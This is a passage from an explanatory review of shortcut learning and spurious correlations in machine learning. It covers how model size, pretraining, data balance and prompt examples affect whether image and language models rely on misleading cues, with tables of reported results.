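The large models got every blond man in the training set right but failed on most new ones. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that these models use the cue for most examples and memorise the exceptions. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so it has to find a pattern that works for all the groups.

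In a test of this on synthetic data, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large models did best on the worst group when noise replaced the cue or when the cue was right for only half of the examples, so size was harmful only when the cue was usually right.

### What it costs to follow the cue

A small example shows why a large model may prefer the cue. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each labelled +1 or −1. The cue equals the label in 95 of them and its opposite in the other 5. The intended feature is noisier, with the right sign in 80 examples and the wrong sign in 20. Each example also has its own extra input, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all the others. These extra inputs represent a large model's capacity to memorise.

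A linear model fits the data if every example gets a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label. Gradient descent tends towards the fitting model with the smallest norm. If the model gives the cue a weight of 1, 95 examples score 1 and the 5 exceptions score −1. Each exception then needs its own weight of size 2, which adds 4 to the squared norm, for a total of 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. If the model uses the intended feature instead, it has 20 examples to correct, and the squared norm is 1 + 20 × 4 = 81.

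| Training examples | Squared norm when following the cue | Squared norm when following the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cue right in 95, wrong in 5 | 21 | 81 |
| Cue right in 75, wrong in 25 | 101 | 81 |
| Cue right in 5, wrong in 5 | 21 | 9 |

The model can also combine the cue and the intended feature. If their errors are independent, the smallest-norm fit to the 95 examples where the cue holds and the 5 where it fails gives the cue a weight of about 0.80 and the intended feature about 0.16, with a squared norm of 17.8. The private weights don't affect new examples, so the cue, which has the larger weight, decides every answer. The model gets all new examples right where the cue holds and all of them wrong where it fails, for an average error of 5%. A model that used only the intended feature would have an error of 20% in each group, so selecting by average error alone would favour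 the model that fails on every exception.

Giving the exceptions more weight doesn't help a large model, because it has to fit every example whatever the weights, and the smallest-norm fit stays the same. It can help a small model, which lacks the private inputs and so can't fit every example. If the 5 exceptions together count as much as the other 95 examples, the cue is right for half of the total weight and the intended feature for 80%, so the small model does better with the intended feature.

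As a remedy, Sagawa and colleagues tried discarding examples until every group was as small as the rarest (last row of the table), which left only 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data with the rare groups weighted up. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively.

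Their general proof follows the same reasoning. The squared norm needed to follow the cue grows with the number of exceptions, while that needed to follow the intended feature grows with the total number of examples. The proof requires the cue to be less noisy than the intended feature. In the example above, an intended feature that was right for all 100 examples would need a squared norm of only 1, far less than the cue would. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a network might also fail to use an accurate rule because the rule is complex, as Shah and colleagues found with their unreliable simple input.

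In grokking, training that favours small weights leads to the general rule, because on a large enough table the rule needs smaller weights than storing the answers does. When the data contain a misleading shortcut, the same training can favour a cue plus a few memorised exceptions. A network can therefore reach the solution with the smallest weights, and memorise very little, without finding the intended rule.

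### Cues in prompts

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted cues in such examples. In one test, the prompt contained four reviews labelled positive or negative, and the researchers added a meaningless cue to those with one of the labels. They then added the same cue to test reviews with the other label. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."

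They report that larger models rely more on the cues. The table shows their results for Meta's OPT models, averaged over four classification datasets and two extraction datasets. In the extraction datasets, the model had to copy out a detail such as a film director's name.

| Parameters | Classification accuracy without the cue | Drop with a word as cue | Drop with a sentence as cue | Drop in extraction tasks |
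|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points | 9.2 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points | 5.5 points |

The trend comes mostly from the largest model's reaction to a single word. With a sentence as the cue, size made little difference, and in extraction the larger models lost less accuracy. Tang and colleagues also found that the word cue lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 points in the smaller of two GPT-2 models and 33.7 points in the larger. But the smaller model scored about 50% on these two-way tasks even without the cue, so it was only guessing.

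In these prompts, the cue always appears with the same label, so a model that follows it has found a real pattern in the examples. A larger model may be better at noticing such patterns. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a similar case, in which the prompt contains examples of bets and the right answer depends on each bet's expected value. In every example, bets with a positive expected value won and the others lost. Small models answered new questions roughly at random. Larger ones judged each bet by its outcome, and were consistently wrong when a good bet lost or a bad one won.

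Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested misleading cues that models had learned in training. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer", but a model that relies on shared words will get this wrong. The table gives the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 chat models on cases where the shortcut fails. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%.

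| Prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| With three worked examples | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| Question only, with step-by-step reasoning | 46.0% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
| With three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more unless they reason step by step. The second row fits this conclusion, but the first shows no trend. Without worked examples, the three model sizes scored 46.4%, 6.0% and 53.8% on a related type of exception. The drop to 3.6% may also depend on which three examples the prompt contained. GPT-4, a more capable model, got 99.3% of the same exceptions right with three worked examples, so a strong model does not necessarily rely on this cue.

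In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Anthropic's Claude models predicted students' grades less accurately the longer they reasoned, apparently because they gave more weight to irrelevant details. Adding worked examples to the prompt removed the effect. Examples in a prompt can therefore create a shortcut or correct one, depending on whether they include cases where the shortcut fails.

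### Larger models that relied less on cues

In other experiments, larger models did better on exceptions. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language models of many sizes without giving extra weight to the rare groups. On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer ResNet with a 152-layer one lowered the worst-group error by about 18% when both had been pretrained on other images. Larger pretrained language models also did better on the worst group in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like those in Yuan and colleagues' task. On CelebA, size made no clear difference. Networks that started from random weights got neither better nor worse with size.

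Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, varied model size and the amount of pretraining text. They trained each model on MultiNLI, then tested it on HANS, a set of pairs of sentences that share many words, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on HANS |
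|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, from random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base, 110 million parameters | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT large, 340 million parameters | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | About 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | About 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

More parameters and more text both helped, and the smaller model trained on ten times as much text did better than the larger one. The gain did not carry over to a harder test, in which swapping two words changes the meaning of a question. All the models scored between 36% and 43% on that test, and the one without pretraining did about as well as the largest.

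*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on questions that came with retrieved documents, and varied irrelevant features of those documents. As in earlier work, larger models were generally less affected, but none was immune. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was less robust than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from.

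### Why the results differ

Whether a model relies on the cue depends heavily on how often the training data contradicts it. MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and in 727 of them the second sentence reuses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models did well on HANS by generalising from exceptions of this kind. When they removed more and more of the pairs that contradicted the cue, starting with the strongest contradictions, accuracy on HANS fell until most pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. The largest model with the most pretraining text did only slightly better than the others.

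Some kinds of exception are also harder to learn than others. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from the two tests, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but needed nearly 12,000 examples to approach 90% on the word-swapping test. Models also take longer to learn from exceptions than from ordinary pairs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Comparing model sizes after three passes may therefore measure how fast each model learns the exceptions rather than whether it can learn them.

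Pretraining may explain why Pham and colleagues saw an improvement on Waterbirds where Sagawa and colleagues did not. A larger pretrained network has probably learned more about what birds look like, which makes the intended feature less noisy and so easier to use. Sagawa and colleagues kept one pretrained network fixed and added random features on top of it. This gave the model more room to memorise exceptions but no new knowledge of birds. When Pham and colleagues ran a similar experiment, the worst-group error also stayed near 50% once there were more than about 1,000 features.

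Regularisation can also change the result if it is strong enough to stop the model from memorising. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights heavily and counted rare groups more heavily in the loss, their large models no longer fitted all the training data. Worst-group error fell a great deal, but average error rose. On CelebA a small network still did best on the worst group, while on Waterbirds the larger models now did better. The penalty didn't help unless rare groups counted for more, because following the cue still gave a low average loss.

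Comparisons between published models usually mix the effects of size and data, because developers tend to train larger models on more text or images. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tried to separate these effects in 194 models that connect images with text. Across all the models, size was the best predictor of overall performance (correlation 0.68), but it barely correlated with performance on tests that combine several misleading cues (0.05). When only size varied, larger models gained an average of 2.6% in accuracy on ImageNet and lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading surroundings. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size.

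*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Models of all three sizes learned accidental patterns from those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest learned them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Tang and colleagues did report a trend with size for cues in prompts, so a larger model may be better at detecting a cue in its prompt without being more likely to learn one during training.

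*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, and they often failed on pictures chosen to break 124 misleading patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial exceptions to such patterns improved their answers, even for patterns the new examples didn't cover, but lowered their overall performance. These patterns hold most of the time, so a model that stops using them loses accuracy on ordinary cases unless it learns a better cue.
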